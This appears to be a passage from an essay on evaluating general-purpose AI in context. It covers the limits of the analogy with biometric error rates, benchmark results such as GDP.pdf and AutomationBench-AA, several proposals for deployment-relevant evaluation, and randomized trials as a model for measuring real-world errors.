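
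### Where the analogy weakens

A false match rate from verification can sometimes predict errors in search, because both tasks use the same feature vectors. A language model writes a new text for every request, so we can't calculate its error rate in booking flights from its error rate in summarising contracts.

Errors are also hard to count when outputs are open-ended, because a report can get ten facts right and leave out the eleventh, whereas a search candidate is either the right person or not. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents. It has 1,275 criteria across 100 documents, and an answer must meet every criterion for its task to count as a success. The best model in early September, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 33.2% of tasks. If each task has about 13 criteria and errors are independent, a model that met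 each criterion 92% of the time would get roughly the same score. Someone who needs one figure from a document would therefore encounter errors much less often than someone who has to sign off the whole answer.

Instead of a single threshold, the operator of an AI agent can change its instructions, tools and permissions, or how long the model reasons before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of families it answered perfectly fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The same kind of change made almost no difference for Gemini 4 Neon. Unlike a higher match threshold, more reasoning can reduce one kind of error without increasing another, though it takes more time and money.

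Finally, testers disagree on what counts as an error. Kelly and colleagues treat a refusal as a failure, since their questions are harmless and have answers. Artificial Analysis treats declining to answer as better than a wrong answer. Both choices make sense for their tests, but a cautious model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

The arithmetic applies only roughly to language models. The stronger reason to test them in their actual use is that the actions that follow their outputs, and the people those actions affect, vary with the use.

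### Proposals for evaluating general-purpose AI in context

Several recent proposals start from this problem. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports a gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness across 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law. It proposes that evaluators identify the people affected and their goals, choose indicators for those goals, describe how the AI is supposed to help, and measure over time whether people become more capable. For example, an AI tutor would have to improve what students can do, not just answer exam questions.

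*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify the context of use. It draws on earlier proposals, including *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025). The thesis *Measuring the Machine* (2026) proposes mapping the model and the social system around it, and marking where on the map each measurement needs checking.

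*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies and organised them into a framework that runs from the design of an evaluation to its publication. The studies' definitions of "evaluation" ranged from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society. The number of recommendations is not evidence that following them reduces harm, and the 28 deployments are better evidence of the problem than of any particular solution.

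The benchmark AutomationBench-AA gives agents work tasks in simulated business software and counts the objectives they complete without breaking set rules. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, at 69%. Harvey LAB-AA gives no credit for legal work that contains a serious fabrication, even if the work meets every other criterion. These tests come closer to real use because they count some of the errors that matter there. But simulated customers, like volunteers in a mock-up of a border gate, can't show how many real customers an agent harms or whether staff notice its mistakes.

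The Swedish mammography trial is a better model for measuring that. It compared two ways of running a screening programme, including the radiologists, and followed the women for two years to find the cancers each had missed. A company could test an agent by randomly assigning customers' cases to staff with or without it, then counting the errors that reach customers and measuring how long they take to correct.
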